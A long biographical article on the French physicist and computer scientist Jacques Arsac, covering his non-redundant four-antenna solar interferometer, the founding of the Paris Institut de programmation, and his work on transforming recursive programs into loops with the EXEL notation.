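# Jacques Arsac: from radio astronomy to university informatics in France

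## Who was Jacques Arsac, and what did he do in radio astronomy?

Jacques Arsac (1 February 1929 – 14 January 2014) was a French physicist who started out in radio astronomy and became one of the first professors of informatics in France. His early career, outlined in the Académie des sciences notice *Jacques Arsac*, was conventional for a French academic. He entered the École normale supérieure, the Paris school that trains many of the country's researchers and teachers, in 1948. He passed the agrégation in physics, the competitive examination for teaching posts, in 1952 and received his doctorate in 1955. He then founded the Paris Observatory's computing centre (1959), took a chair of programming in Paris (1965), headed the Institut de programmation there from 1967 and became professor emeritus in 1991. The Académie elected him a correspondent, a rank distinct from full membership, in 1980.

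"Informatics" translates *informatique*, the French word for what English speakers mostly call computer science. Philippe Dreyfus, a French computing pioneer, proposed the word in 1962 at a seminar of the French association for computing and information processing. Arsac (1995), in *De l'ordinateur à l'informatique*, recalled that Dreyfus wanted a convenient answer when people asked what he did, and that the word did not yet correspond to anything. In his tribute *Jacques Arsac, astronome et informaticien*, the computer scientist Maurice Nivat (2014), a fellow correspondent of the Académie, noted that France adopted the new name while the United States kept "computer science". The work described below dates from 1952 to 1961, before Dreyfus proposed the word.

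### The radio astronomers of the École normale

After the Second World War, Britain, Canada and Australia built their radio astronomy with radar engineers and spare radar sets from the war. France had missed most of the radar work, but Yves Rocard, who ran the physics laboratory at the École normale, saw a research field in the wartime discovery that the Sun emits radio waves. In 1946 a group formed in his laboratory under Jean-François Denisse and Jean-Louis Steinberg. Few members knew any electronics, and none had a background in astronomy. They put an American searchlight mirror and a German radar dish on the laboratory roof and began observing. *Highlighting the History of French Radio Astronomy* (Orchiston, Steinberg and colleagues, 2009) describes the group's early solar work in detail.

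That account has six authors, five of whom, including Arsac, had worked with the group, so it is largely a history by participants. It lists Arsac among those who "soon joined" Denisse and Steinberg, but he only entered the school in 1948. Its biographical note gives 1952 as the year he started radio astronomy, which is more plausible. Arsac later placed his beginnings in Denisse's laboratory at Meudon, the Paris Observatory's site outside the city, but this leaves out the first two years, since the group only moved to the Observatory in 1954.

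Arsac said in 1995 that he took on the calculating problems because overly formal theory did not attract him and he was not meticulous enough to be a good observer.

### How two antennas measure a brightness profile

A single radio dish gives a very blurred view because it smears together everything within an angle of roughly the wavelength divided by the dish's diameter. Arsac's group did much of its solar work at 9,350 MHz, a wavelength of 3.2 cm. At that wavelength, a dish 1.1 m across has a blur of nearly 2°, while the Sun is half a degree wide. Such a dish can measure how much the Sun emits but not which part of the Sun the emission comes from. To pick out a tenth of the Sun's width, a single dish would need to be about 35 m across.

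An interferometer gets the detail without the giant dish by combining the signals of two or more antennas. If two antennas stand a distance D apart on an east–west line, both facing the Sun, a wave from a point straight in front of them reaches both at the same moment, and the two signals add. A wave from a point at a small angle θ to one side travels an extra distance of about Dθ to reach the farther antenna (with θ in radians). If that extra distance is a whole number of wavelengths, the signals still add. If it is half a wavelength more than that, they cancel. The pair therefore responds to the sky in alternating sensitive and insensitive stripes, and neighbouring sensitive stripes are λ/D apart, where λ is the wavelength.

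The Earth's rotation then carries the Sun through the stripes. If the emission came from a single point, the output would swing between a maximum and zero. A broad disk covering several stripes would always lie partly on sensitive stripes and partly on insensitive ones, so the swing would nearly vanish. The depth of the swing, which astronomers call the visibility, therefore measures how strongly the Sun's brightness varies on one scale, λ/D. The inverse, D/λ, is the number of stripes per unit of angle, called a spatial frequency. The timing of the swing shows where the bright parts lie relative to the stripes.

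In symbols, write B(θ) for the brightness of a thin north–south strip of the Sun at angle θ, and u for D/λ. Depth and timing together give the complex number

V(u) = ∫ B(θ) e^(−2πiuθ) dθ

which is the Fourier transform of B at a single value of u. Move the antennas and you get another value. Once you have enough of them, the inverse transform

B(θ) = ∫ V(u) e^(2πiuθ) du

returns the brightness. It returns a profile across the disk rather than a picture, because antennas on an east–west line cannot tell apart two points in the same north–south strip.

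The group put this into practice at Marcoussis, a field station about 20 km south of Paris, where it set up two antennas with an adjustable spacing in late 1952. Alon, Arsac and Steinberg wanted to know whether the Sun is brighter at its edge at a wavelength of 3.2 cm. Eclipse observations had narrowed the possibilities to two models, one with a bright ring at 1.07 solar radii that supplied 16% of the emission, the other with a ring at 1.04 radii that supplied 12%. The measurements from the first half of 1953 fitted both. In the last three months of 1954 they measured again, plotted visibility against spacing and took the Fourier transform of the curve. The resulting profile was clearly wider than the visible Sun, and its sloping edges were compatible with a bright rim. Orchiston and colleagues note that both findings confirmed the eclipse results.

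### Four antennas, six spacings

Two antennas can measure only one spacing at a time, and the Sun can change between measurements. A row of fixed antennas measures many spacings at once. W. N. Christiansen had built such a row at Potts Hill in Sydney, but its antennas were evenly spaced, so many pairs measured the same spacing. For example, seven antennas at positions 0 to 6 form 21 pairs but give only six different spacings. Six pairs measure spacing 1, five measure spacing 2, and so on down to one pair for spacing 6. Radio astronomers call this repetition redundancy.

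Arsac studied what happens when you remove antennas from an evenly spaced row. He called the result an incomplete array. Orchiston and colleagues give accounts of where he got the idea that differ slightly but could all be true. They write in one passage that he knew of Christiansen's array but took an independent approach, inspired mainly by French work in optics, and in another that Christiansen's array inspired him and several colleagues. They also credit the two-antenna instrument at Marcoussis.

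His doctoral thesis of 1955 combined the theory of antenna arrays with the construction of one, and the array went up at Marcoussis that year. It had four metal dishes, each 1.1 m in diameter, at positions 0, 1, 4 and 6. Four antennas make six pairs:

| Pair of positions | Spacing in units | Distance | Width of one stripe cycle on the sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1.8 m | 60′ |
| 4 and 6 | 2 | 3.7 m | 30′ |
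| 1 and 4 | 3 | 5.5 m | 20′ |
| 0 and 4 | 4 | 7.3 m | 15′ |
| 1 and 6 | 5 | 9.2 m | 12′ |
| 0 and 6 | 6 | 11.0 m | 10′ |

Every spacing from 1 to 6 occurs, and none occurs twice. Four dishes do the job of seven. (Wallace Babcock had arrived at the same four numbers slightly earlier, when he was looking for radio channels that would not interfere with one another. Mathematicians now call such a set a perfect Golomb ruler.)

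The distances in metres follow from one observed fact. If you add the signals of the four antennas, the power received from a point at angle θ is proportional to

4 + 2(cos φ + cos 2φ + cos 3φ + cos 4φ + cos 5φ + cos 6φ), with φ = 2πdθ/λ

where d is the unit spacing. All six cosines reach their maximum together when φ is a multiple of 2π, that is, at angles λ/d apart. These are the lobes of the array, the narrow strips of sky to which it is most sensitive, and in Arsac's instrument they were 1° apart. One degree is 0.01745 radians, so d = 0.0321 m / 0.01745, or about 1.8 m, and the whole array was about 11 m long.

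The lobes were 1° apart and the Sun is half a degree wide, so it left one lobe before it entered the next, and successive scans did not overlap. Each dish covered about 7° of sky from east to west, enough for the Sun to cross six lobes, roughly four minutes apart. One day's observation therefore gave six scans of the Sun without anyone moving an antenna.

Besides needing fewer antennas, Arsac's arrangement gives all six cosines in the formula the same factor, 2. With seven evenly spaced antennas, the factors would be 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, so the coarsest structure would come through six times as strongly as the finest, and the record would look smoother than the Sun is.

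### Why it stops at four

Arsac stated in a long 1956 paper that no array of more than four antennas can transmit all its spatial frequencies equally.

Only the two end antennas can produce the longest spacing, so it occurs exactly once. If all spacings are to count equally, each of the others must occur exactly once too. If n antennas meet this condition, the spacings of their n(n−1)/2 pairs must be the whole numbers from 1 to n(n−1)/2, and the largest is the length of the array.

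The n−1 gaps between neighbouring antennas are all different, and they add up to the length of the array, n(n−1)/2. This is also the smallest sum that n−1 different positive whole numbers can have, 1 + 2 + … + (n−1). So the gaps must be the numbers 1 to n−1, in some order.

Two adjacent gaps add up to the spacing between another pair of antennas. This sum must be at least n, because single gaps already give every spacing from 1 to n−1.

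Any neighbour of gap 1 must be at least n−1, so gap 1 can only lie beside gap n−1, and together they make the spacing n. Any neighbour of gap 2 must be at least n−2, but gap n−2 would make the spacing n a second time, so gap 2 can also only lie beside gap n−1.

Gaps 1 and 2 can each be next to only gap n−1, so they sit at opposite ends of the row with gap n−1 between them. The whole row is therefore 1, n−1, 2, which has three gaps and so four antennas. With n = 4, the gaps are 1, 3 and 2, and the antennas are at 0, 1, 4 and 6. Arsac's array is the only one of its size, apart from its mirror image.

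Five antennas cannot give an unbroken run of spacings without repeating one. Positions 0, 1, 4, 9 and 11 make all the spacings different but leave out 6, while positions 0, 1, 4, 7 and 9 give every spacing from 1 to 9 but repeat 3. Arsac warned in the same paper against leaving out a spacing, because the absence of one spatial frequency may introduce errors that nobody can correct afterwards.

### An instrument that failed and an idea that lasted

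The array worked to some extent. On 3 February 1955 it recorded six clean scans of the Sun, and scans from three successive days could be laid over one another. The Sun was near the minimum of its activity cycle and showed no bright radio patches, so the records were suitable for determining the base level of the quiet Sun's emission at 9,350 MHz. Soon afterwards the group moved the instrument to its new field station at Nançay, where it produced no useful scientific results.

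Denisse, whom Orchiston and colleagues quote, later gave two reasons. The four dishes had a combined collecting area of less than 4 m², which limited sensitivity, and the technology of the time did not allow the accurate phase adjustments that the design required. Phase is the timing of the waves, and to control it, the signals from the four antennas have to travel paths of precisely matched length before they meet. At a wavelength of 3.2 cm, an error of one millimetre in the path shifts a signal by about 11° of its cycle. The design makes this worse because each antenna takes part in three of the six pairs, so one badly adjusted antenna spoils half the measurements, and no second pair measures the same spacing to help average out the error. Monique Pick, who joined the team at Nançay, remembered working on the phase problem with Arsac for some time before they gave up.

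The group's later instruments used other designs. Mukul Kundu, who had first worked with Arsac at Marcoussis, went back to two antennas and used the Earth's rotation to vary their effective spacing over the day. His measurements of active regions on the Sun contributed to solar physics. In 1958 the observatory completed an array of sixteen antennas for one-dimensional profiles at 9,350 MHz, a task Arsac had wanted to do with four.

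Orchiston and colleagues conclude that Arsac's interferometer did not contribute meaningfully to solar research but paved the way for all later non-redundant arrays of its type. The first claim is easy to believe, since Arsac was a co-author. The second is more generous, and "all" is hard to check. His theorem that more than four antennas must repeat some spacings did leave an obvious problem open, which was how few repetitions are possible. Moffet (1968), in *Minimum-redundancy linear arrays*, took up the general case. A standard measure of redundancy is the number of antenna pairs divided by the longest spacing in an unbroken run. It is 3.5 for the even row of seven, 10/9 for the five antennas at 0, 1, 4, 7 and 9, and exactly 1 for Arsac's four. Moffet described a class of arrays that minimize this ratio for a given number of antennas, and found that it approaches 4/3 when there are many.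 Even a large array therefore needs only about a third more pairs than it has spacings to measure. Moffet also discussed using such arrays in aperture synthesis, which combines measurements from many pairs of small telescopes to obtain the detail of one very large telescope.

### From antennas to calculation

Arsac next asked what any array, however well built, can reveal about the sky. Bracewell and Roberts (1954), in *Aerial Smoothing in Radio Astronomy*, had already shown that an antenna registers nothing above a certain spatial frequency, which depends on its size, and that it changes the relative strengths of the frequencies below that limit. Arsac (1957), in *Application of Mathematical Theories of Approximation to Aerial Smoothing in Radio Astronomy*, treated an array as this kind of filter. The Marcoussis array passed a constant and six frequencies, so its record of the Sun was always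 a sum of those seven terms. Mathematicians had long studied how well such trigonometric sums can approximate a given function.

It follows that the contrast in the image has an upper limit for any array, because a sum of waves cannot rise from dark to bright more steeply than its finest waves permit. A linear transformation can also convert the results of one array into those of another of the same length. Both pass the same frequencies with different weights, so you can divide out one set of weights and multiply by the other. This requires weights that are not zero, which is why a missing spacing is much worse than a weak one. Without noise, the shape of an array of a given length therefore matters less than one might expect. But dividing by a small weight also magnifies the receiver's noise, so Arsac looked for a compromise between the systematic error of a finite array and the random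 error of the measurements.

Calculation can correct part of the distortion an instrument introduces into an image, and Arsac used it in optics as well as radio astronomy. According to the Académie des sciences, he used approximation theory to correct optical images distorted by the instrument's aberrations, notably an image of Saturn's rings. In 1959 he published an approximate correction for the blurring caused by the lobe of a radio telescope, together with a study of how to determine very small apparent diameters. The Académie adds that he used his methods of calculation for the large radio telescope at Nançay, a working instrument whose design and construction were led by Steinberg and M. Parise.

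His book *Transformation de Fourier et théorie des distributions* appeared in 1961. Distributions are generalised functions, which Laurent Schwartz had made rigorous in the 1940s, and they can have all their weight concentrated at single points. Work on antenna arrays requires them because no ordinary function can describe an idealised star, which is a point with no width and a finite total brightness, or a row of very small antennas. Distributions also make the mathematics simple. The Fourier transform of an endless row of evenly spaced points is another such row, and the closer the points are in one row, the wider apart they are in the other. The calculation above, in which a unit spacing of 1.8 m gives lobes 1° apart, is an example of this relationship. Prentice Hall published an English translation of the book in 1966, a year after Arsac took up his chair of programming.

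## How did he come to computing, and what did he do at the Institut de programmation?

Arsac's antenna work involved a lot of calculation, and in 1956 the astronomer Jean-Claude Pecker urged him to take a programming course for the IBM 650, an early commercial computer. The course convinced Arsac that the Paris Observatory should have its own computer, and he and Bernard Vauquois, another researcher at Meudon, began trying to persuade their colleagues.

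The two of them gave seminars comparing the computer to the electromechanical calculators that astronomers already had on their desks, with some memory added for intermediate results. To explain what a program was, they could point to a room at the Institut d'Astrophysique in Paris where about twenty women calculated from written instructions. Malherbe (2023), in *Soixante ans d'informatique scientifique à l'Observatoire de Paris*, quotes Arsac's 1988 description of these instructions: multiply column 1 by column 2 and add column 3; if column 4 is not zero, divide by it and write the result in column 5; otherwise, copy column 2 into column 5. This is already very close to a program, since it has a fixed sequence of operations and a test that determines which one comes next.

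They also argued that a computer would help the Observatory at least as much as a new telescope, because it would extract fine detail that astronomers had so far neglected in their observations. André Danjon, the director, was easily convinced. In 1959 the Observatory bought a used 650 that IBM was replacing at the place Vendôme in Paris, and gave Arsac the job of setting up and running a computing centre around it.

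### The machine at Meudon and its compiler

The 650 weighed several tonnes and had a memory of 2,000 words, each holding ten decimal digits and a sign. The words sat on the surface of a magnetic drum that turned 12,500 times a minute, or once every 4.8 milliseconds, so the machine had to wait 2.4 milliseconds on average for any given word to come round. Arsac put its top speed at 2,000 operations a second, which leaves only half a millisecond for each. A program could get near that speed only if the words it needed happened to arrive at the right moment. (Each instruction on the 650 included the address of the next one, so a patient programmer could spread the instructions around the drum to reduce the waiting.)

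Users punched their program and data into cards, the machine punched its results into more cards, and a printer listed those results. Arsac later found it hard to imagine that anyone had accepted such conditions, let alone found them attractive.

IBM supplied only an assembler with the machine. An assembler lets the programmer write short names instead of numerical codes, but each line still stands for one machine instruction, so an astronomer has to break a formula down by hand. A compiler does this automatically. If the astronomer writes D = A + B × C, the compiler first cuts the line into names and operators. Then it uses the grammar of the language to work out that B and C must be multiplied before A is added. It assigns each name a place in memory. Finally, it produces instructions to fetch B, multiply by C, add A and store the result in D, in that order. A line such as D = A + × C breaks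 the grammar, so the compiler rejects it.

Vauquois had left by then for a professorship in Grenoble, so Arsac designed a language for the Observatory's needs and wrote the compiler alone. Malherbe describes the language as a light version of FORTRAN, which IBM had introduced in 1957 for a larger computer, the 704. IBM released its own greatly reduced FORTRAN for the 650 around 1960. Neither Arsac nor Malherbe reports how many astronomers used the Meudon compiler, or for how long.

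The Observatory acquired a second computer, an IBM 1401, in 1963, but researchers still took their big calculations to an IBM 704 in the rue du Maroc, in the north of Paris. It belonged to the Institut Blaise Pascal, the computing institute of the CNRS, France's national research agency. The trip from Meudon took some effort, and it was annoying to arrive and find a grammatical error on the second card. Arsac wrote a program for the 1401 that checked the grammar of FORTRAN programs without translating them, so people could correct their cards before setting out.

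Arsac also did research on numerical methods, because he had noticed that researchers at Meudon lacked good ways to compute integrals. The usual approach is to replace the function with a polynomial close to it and integrate the polynomial exactly. Arsac instead looked for another linear operation, close to integration, that he could carry out exactly on the original function. He gave an invited lecture on this approach in New York in 1965, at the congress of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP). By then he was already teaching programming in Paris.

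### How the institute came about

The Institut de programmation also started in the rue du Maroc. The fullest account of its origins is the brochure it published for its tenth anniversary in 1973. Insiders wrote it, partly for their own amusement, but they give names, dates and numbers year by year.

In 1961, René de Possel ran the numerical computing laboratory of the Institut Blaise Pascal and held the Paris chair of numerical analysis. *Les débuts de l'informatique dans les universités* (Grossetti and Mounier-Kuhn, 1995) describes him as a brilliant mathematician who had turned from the abstract mathematics of the Bourbaki group to applied mathematics. He had no premises, so he and his colleagues A. Lentin and L. Nolin worked among the pipes in the cellars of the Institut Henri Poincaré.

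There were few programmers and hardly any professional training. Manufacturers gave hasty courses, people learned the rest at work, and employers competed for anyone who could program. The CNRS was at a particular disadvantage because it based salaries on traditional university degrees. No degree in programming existed, so it could offer programmers only very low pay, and they left. De Possel's group concluded that they needed a course leading to a diploma that the civil service would officially recognize. Joseph Pérès, the dean of the Faculty of Sciences, approved the idea but died soon afterwards.

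In June 1962 the group published a 21-page plan for an "Institut de programmation" with three levels of training:

- programmer-coder
- programmer-analyst
- analyst in information processing

The group started teaching programming without waiting for permission. An existing short diploma included a certificate in technology, a subject people associated with bolts and pistons. The group defined a technology certificate in programming and attached it to de Possel's chair. In 1963, about fifteen students were taking it, and a few other people sat in, including a professor.

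Henri Couarraze, who ran the statistics service at the Ministry of Education, also helped. He wanted a national file of students, and the Institut Blaise Pascal agreed to try this out at the Faculty of Sciences, although the CNRS objected that it was administration and not research. Couarraze then suggested that de Possel's group ask for an institute within the Faculty, which would be freer to set its own admission rules, courses and diplomas. The sociologist Michaël Vicente (2017), in *« Gestionnarisation » précoce et mobilisation de la notion de pénurie*, concludes that the institute owed its development to this administrative request. That seems too strong, because the brochure places Couarraze's intervention after the June 1962 plan, which already had the institute in its title. He contributed a legal form and an ally in the ministry.

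De Possel had managed to get university money for a computer, a British Elliott 803, but the Faculty did not want such a strange object. It gave the machine to the CNRS and then borrowed it back, which took two administrative procedures.

The national council for higher education approved the institute and the first two levels before the summer of 1963, and the ministerial decree followed in November. De Possel became director and needed a deputy. The brochure calls Arsac "incontestably" the most competent and best qualified person for the job. He agreed to leave astronomy and began work at once, but his official appointment took a long time. For several months Maurice Nivat, then a junior assistant, was the only teacher formally on the staff. The others came from de Possel's chair, the Institut Blaise Pascal or outside. The delay may explain why Arsac remembered de Possel calling him in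 1964, although the brochure says he was already at work in 1963.

The CNRS lent the institute its rooms in the rue du Maroc, in buildings that had housed all sorts of trades in the nineteenth century. Arsac's office was above a former donkey stable.

Third-level teaching began in 1964–65 with 13 students, several of whom had come up through the institute's own courses. The founders then felt ready for more students, but they were slow to come until the institute advertised in *Le Monde*. In 1965–66 it had 259 students, with 93 at the first level, 86 at the second and 80 at the third. It had eight teaching staff of its own, two of them full professors: Arsac, who had just received his chair of programming, and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, a mathematician who had worked with the linguist Noam Chomsky.

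### Who founded it?

Almost all the evidence points to de Possel as the institute's founder. The brochure credits him with conceiving the project and carrying it through with the help of Lentin and Nolin, and its stated main aim is to do justice to his foresight and tenacity. Grossetti and Mounier-Kuhn also name him as the founder, although they give the year of the plan, 1962, instead of the year of the decree. Arsac himself said that de Possel called him to the institute just after creating it. The brochure is good evidence on this point because Arsac was a senior professor at the institute when it appeared, and there was no obvious reason to play down Arsac's part.

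The exception is the Academia Europaea, which elected Arsac in 1989. Its page on him has the entry "1967 Founder of Institut de programmation de Paris", but the institute had been running for over three years by 1967, when Arsac became its director. The Académie des sciences notice calls him "founding director" of the Observatory's computing centre in 1959 and "director" of the institute in 1967. The Academia Europaea page calls him director of the centre and founder of the institute, so someone may have copied a similar list and put "founding" on the wrong line.

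Nivat accepts that de Possel created the institute but calls Arsac its soul, its engine and the one-man band who did everything. He remembered Arsac fighting all day, and probably part of the night, to write compilers, build up the courses, find and train teachers, attract students and get other disciplines to make room. Nivat was there from the first months, so his account carries some weight. But he was writing a tribute to a dead colleague, and "everything" cannot be literally true, since Lentin, Nolin and Jean Suchard did much of the early teaching and Nicole Zinck ran the administration. His account is more convincing as evidence that Arsac turned a decree into a working school. De Possel had two other posts to fill, and the brochure also presents Arsac as the obvious choice.

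### What the students learned

Arsac's first teaching at the institute grew into a course on ALGOL, a programming language that teachers preferred to FORTRAN because its grammar was more precise. Beginners had trouble with ideas that now seem elementary, such as the difference between the number of a memory cell, called its address, and the cell's contents. Arsac compared memory to a shoe shop, where the number on a box identifies it whatever shoes are inside. This comparison worked until a cell contained the address of another cell, when some students in every class got lost.

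FORTRAN could also confuse beginners with the instruction I = I + 1. Arsac's colleague Jean Vignes once introduced the language to researchers at the French petroleum institute, and a listener who had been good at mathematics told him afterwards that he had followed everything up to that line. The line is absurd as an equation, but as an instruction it means "take the value of I, add one, and make the result the new value of I", so I stands for a value on the right and for the name of a storage place on the left. ALGOL uses := instead of =, and Arsac's students learned to read it aloud as "takes the value".

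The institute had to train programmers without knowing whether they would end up in a laboratory or in a company's accounts department, so it could not teach only numerical calculation. Business data come in files, and how a program processes a file depends on where the file is stored: it has to read a magnetic tape from the beginning but can go straight to any part of a disk. The teachers added courses on files, on the grammars of programming languages, on compilers and on operating systems, the programs that manage the computer. They also added a course on "non-numerical information processing", or work with strings of characters, queues, stacks, trees and graphs, which Arsac admitted was not always very well structured.

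De Possel was responsible for some of this widening. To show that third-level courses could exist, he had invented a "non-numerical" option within the advanced programme in numerical analysis, called "Problems posed by machine translation" in 1963 and "Mathematical linguistics" in 1964. Mounier-Kuhn describes the same movement elsewhere in France, arguing in *Logic and Computing in France* that computing remained an auxiliary technique of applied mathematics until the early 1960s, when other interests, including mathematical logic and machine translation, converged on the computer. By 1967–68 the institute had a first course in artificial intelligence, which *L'IA à Jussieu avec Jacques Pitrat* (Grandbastien and Baron, 2020) lists together with the first DEA in informatics, a diploma taken at the start of doctoral work.

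Teachers in other countries also had to keep up with a growing subject. In 1964, Arsac joined TC3, IFIP's technical committee on education, which met twice a year under a Professor Buckingham of London. The members compared what they taught and set out to draft a university programme for a discipline that did not yet have an agreed name or place. Some American universities put it under mathematics, others under electrical engineering, and a few had one department of each kind.

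The committee published its programme in 1968. According to the institute's brochure, the committee could not define informatics, so it published course outlines to at least indicate what the subject covered. These were still useful, since a new department could use them to start hiring. It is hard to tell how much the committee influenced the Paris courses, because Arsac brought his experience from Paris to the meetings and the institute already taught most of the new subjects.

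### The master's degrees and the move to Paris VI

The institute awarded its own diplomas. Until 1966, ordinary French university degrees in informatics existed only at postgraduate level. That year the government's reform of university studies, named after the education minister Christian Fouchet, made room for a *maîtrise* in informatics, the master's degree of the time. The Académie des sciences notes that Arsac took part in creating these degrees but does not describe his role. Vicente quotes the historian Pierre Mounier-Kuhn's judgement that the Institut Blaise Pascal was one of the main elements in the pressure group behind them. Grossetti and Mounier-Kuhn date the first ones to about 1967, in Toulouse, Grenoble, Paris and Nancy. Since four cities started at about the same time under a national reform, Arsac can have been only one of several people responsible.

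Many mathematicians and physicists resisted. Vicente, citing Mounier-Kuhn, reports that the mathematician Henri Cartan supposedly exclaimed that nobody was going to create lectureships "in carpentry or in informatics". Students still came, and Vicente gives a figure of up to 600 at master's level at the institute in 1970. In 1973 the institute had roughly 2,000 full-time students across all its courses, including 560 in the master's programme and 323 training as "experts in information processing", the new name for the third level.

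By then the master's degree took two years. First-year students learned ALGOL, FORTRAN and COBOL, the main business language, along with numerical methods, graphs, logic, probability and how the computer worked. In the second year they chose two of nine subjects, which ranged from file systems to automata theory. Arsac taught on the general first-year course and on the compilation course, where students wrote a compiler for part of a small version of ALGOL, a task similar to the one he had faced alone at Meudon. Several of his fellow teachers came from computer manufacturers. Students on the separate engineering courses also spent more than three months in industry.

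After the protests of May 1968, the government abolished the old faculties and divided the University of Paris into thirteen universities. The institute went to Paris VI, while Nivat was at Paris VII by 1973. The informatics staff had depended on a mathematician's chair and borrowed rooms ten years earlier, but at Paris VI the institute was a teaching and research unit with a special status. President A. Herpin wrote in the brochure that this status allowed the staff to decide their own affairs.

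It is unclear when Arsac stopped being director. The Académie des sciences says his term began in 1967 but gives no end date. He was a visiting professor in Montréal in 1970–71, so someone else must have handled the daily work that year, whether or not he kept the title. The latest evidence comes from a conference on education and informatics at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, where he spoke on 25 November 1980. The list of speakers, reproduced in *Le mariage du siècle* (Baudé, 2019), describes him as director of the Institut de programmation and head of informatics at the École normale supérieure. If so, he would have been director for thirteen years, possibly with a break, but a single list is weak evidence because conference organisers often copy old titles.

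## What did his programming research and textbooks teach?

In the 1970s Arsac's research turned to the way people write programs. Arsac (1977), in *Emploi de méthodes constructives en programmation*, described the usual method as sketching a program, running it on some test cases, and repairing whatever went wrong. Tests only cover the cases someone thought of, so some researchers wanted programmers to prove that their programs were correct. Arsac objected that this came too late, because the programmer had to prove a program he had already patched, and people doubted that he could. Arsac wanted him to start from a version simple enough to be obviously right, then keep rewriting it, using rules that preserve its correctness, until it was fast or clear enough to use.

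This was a contribution to structured programming, a movement to build programs from a few kinds of block, each nested inside another. Older programs relied on the GOTO instruction, which sends the computer to any other line, and a program full of such jumps is very hard to follow. Laurent Bloch, who worked at a French statistical institute in the late 1970s, thinks people wrongly reduce the movement to a ban on GOTO. In *La conversion à Unix*, Bloch (2017) describes it as applying Descartes's advice to programming by dividing a large, complicated program into small, simple ones. He credits Arsac, along with the movement's best-known figures, Edsger Dijkstra, Tony Hoare and Ole-Johan Dahl, with helping to rescue his generation of programmers from ignorance. Bloch presents this as a personal view, but he was one of the working programmers the movement was trying to reach.

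The simple starting version is often recursive, meaning it defines a function in terms of the same function applied to a smaller case. Recursive definitions look like mathematics and are fairly easy to check, but the computer must keep track of every unfinished case until it reaches the smallest one. Iteration repeats a group of instructions in a loop and changes the values of a few variables each time. It usually needs less memory, but a loop is harder to check because the same name stands for different values at different moments.

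### The EXEL notation

Arsac wrote his algorithms in EXEL, a notation with French keywords. A conditional is written SI (if) … ALORS (then) … SINON (else) … IS, where IS is SI backwards and marks the end. Braces enclose a loop, which repeats until the computer meets an exclamation mark, pronounced "exit", so a program can leave a loop from the middle without a GOTO. Writing !2 leaves two nested loops at once.

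Arsac probably had more help with EXEL than the Academia Europaea suggests when it calls him its creator. Louis Nolin and G. Ruggiu presented a formal account of EXEL in Boston in 1973. Arsac also cited a 1974 article on EXEL that he wrote with them and J. P. Vasseur for the technical review of the electronics company Thomson-CSF.

### Turning a recursive definition into a loop

The factorial of 4, written 4!, is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. It is a much smaller example than the ones in Arsac's papers and serves here only as an illustration. The recursive definition is

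F(1) = 1, and F(n) = n × F(n − 1) when n is greater than 1.

To compute F(4), the computer has to put off multiplying by 4 until it knows F(3), put off multiplying by 3 until it knows F(2), and so on. A loop can avoid the waiting if it carries the product so far in a second variable, called an accumulator. Define a new function with two arguments, G(n, a) = a × F(n). Then, for n greater than 1,

G(n, a) = a × (n × F(n − 1)) = (a × n) × F(n − 1) = G(n − 1, a × n).

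So you can replace the pair (n, a) by (n − 1, a × n) without changing the answer. Since F(4) = G(4, 1), the computer starts with the pair (4, 1) and stops when n reaches 1, where G(1, a) is simply a. In EXEL this becomes

n ← 4 ; a ← 1 ; { SI n = 1 ALORS ! SINON a ← a × n ; n ← n − 1 IS }

where the arrow means "takes the value".

| n | a | a × n! |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 |
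| 1 | 24 | 24 |

The last column never changes, which is why the loop is correct.

The middle step of the derivation moved the brackets from a × (n × F(n − 1)) to (a × n) × F(n − 1). This is allowed because multiplication is associative, meaning that the grouping of the factors does not affect the product. Subtraction is not associative, since 4 − (3 − (2 − 1)) is 2 but ((4 − 3) − 2) − 1 is −2. If you replaced the multiplication sign in F with a minus sign, the same rewriting would give a loop that runs but returns the wrong number, so a programmer has to check that a rewriting rule applies before using it.

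### What the rules preserve

Besides methods for removing recursion, Arsac used three kinds of transformation, which differ in how much the programmer has to know about the program.

Syntactic transformations look only at its form. One of his rules is

{ α ; φ } = α ; { φ ; α }

where α is a group of instructions that contains no way out of the loop. Both sides carry out α, φ, α, φ and so on in the same order, whatever α and φ happen to do. Rules like this preserve the whole history of the computation, so the new program takes exactly as much time and memory as the old one. The American computer scientist Henry Ledgard had therefore judged them to be of little practical value. Arsac replied that they affect how easy a program is to read and to prove. They can also bring together two instructions that another rule can then simplify.

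That other rule is often a local semantic transformation, which depends on what individual instructions mean. For example, the programmer can merge "add 1 to v" and "add 5 to v" into "add 6 to v", or delete a test whose answer is already known. Both changes shorten the computation and preserve its result. Compilers that try to produce fast code do much the same thing automatically.

Deep semantic transformations rely on a property of the particular program. The programmer follows its execution by hand or on a machine, guesses that something is always true at a certain point, proves it, and uses it to simplify the program. Computer scientists call such statements assertions, and Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare had shown in the late 1960s how to reason with them. One example is that the last column in the factorial table is constant. These transformations preserve the program's result only if the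 guess is true, so they require a proof.

### The Ackermann function

Arsac tried all of this on the Ackermann function, a standard example of a recursive definition that is hard to turn into a loop:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1) when m is greater than 0
- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)) when both are greater than 0

In the last line, the function appears inside itself. It also grows extremely fast. A(2, 1) is 5, but A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits.

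He first removed the middle line by setting A(m, −1) = 1 for any m above 0. The last line then gives A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, A(m, −1)) = A(m − 1, 1), which matches the line he removed. H. G. Rice had used the same convention in a 1965 iterative program, and Arsac admitted he could not tell how essential the convention was to what followed.

Next he looked for a sequence of arguments that all give the same answer, as (4, 1), (3, 4), (2, 12), (1, 24) do for the factorial. If u and v are the current arguments, the definition allows v to be replaced by A(u, v − 1) and u by u − 1. This turns the outer call into a loop, but computing A(u, v − 1) inside the loop still takes a recursive call. That call changes u, and the program needs the old value afterwards. He therefore had the program save u on a stack, where the last value put in is the first to come out, and then removed the call by a general method.

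The program was now iterative, but its stack could become enormous. No rule would have given Arsac the next idea, which came from watching how the stack behaves. He noticed that the program either adds another copy of the top value or removes the top value, subtracts 1 and continues from there. No value can therefore lie on top of a smaller one, so a stack holding 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 is fully described as three 3s, one 2 and two 1s. This let him replace the stack with m counters, one for each possible value. A loop that had repeatedly put the same number on the stack became a single addition to one counter.

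Several pages of syntactic and local changes followed. When the final program computes A(2, 1), its counters for 1 and 2 start at 0 and 1, then become 1 and 1, then 3 and 0. The program then adds 2 to the 3 and stops with the answer, 5.

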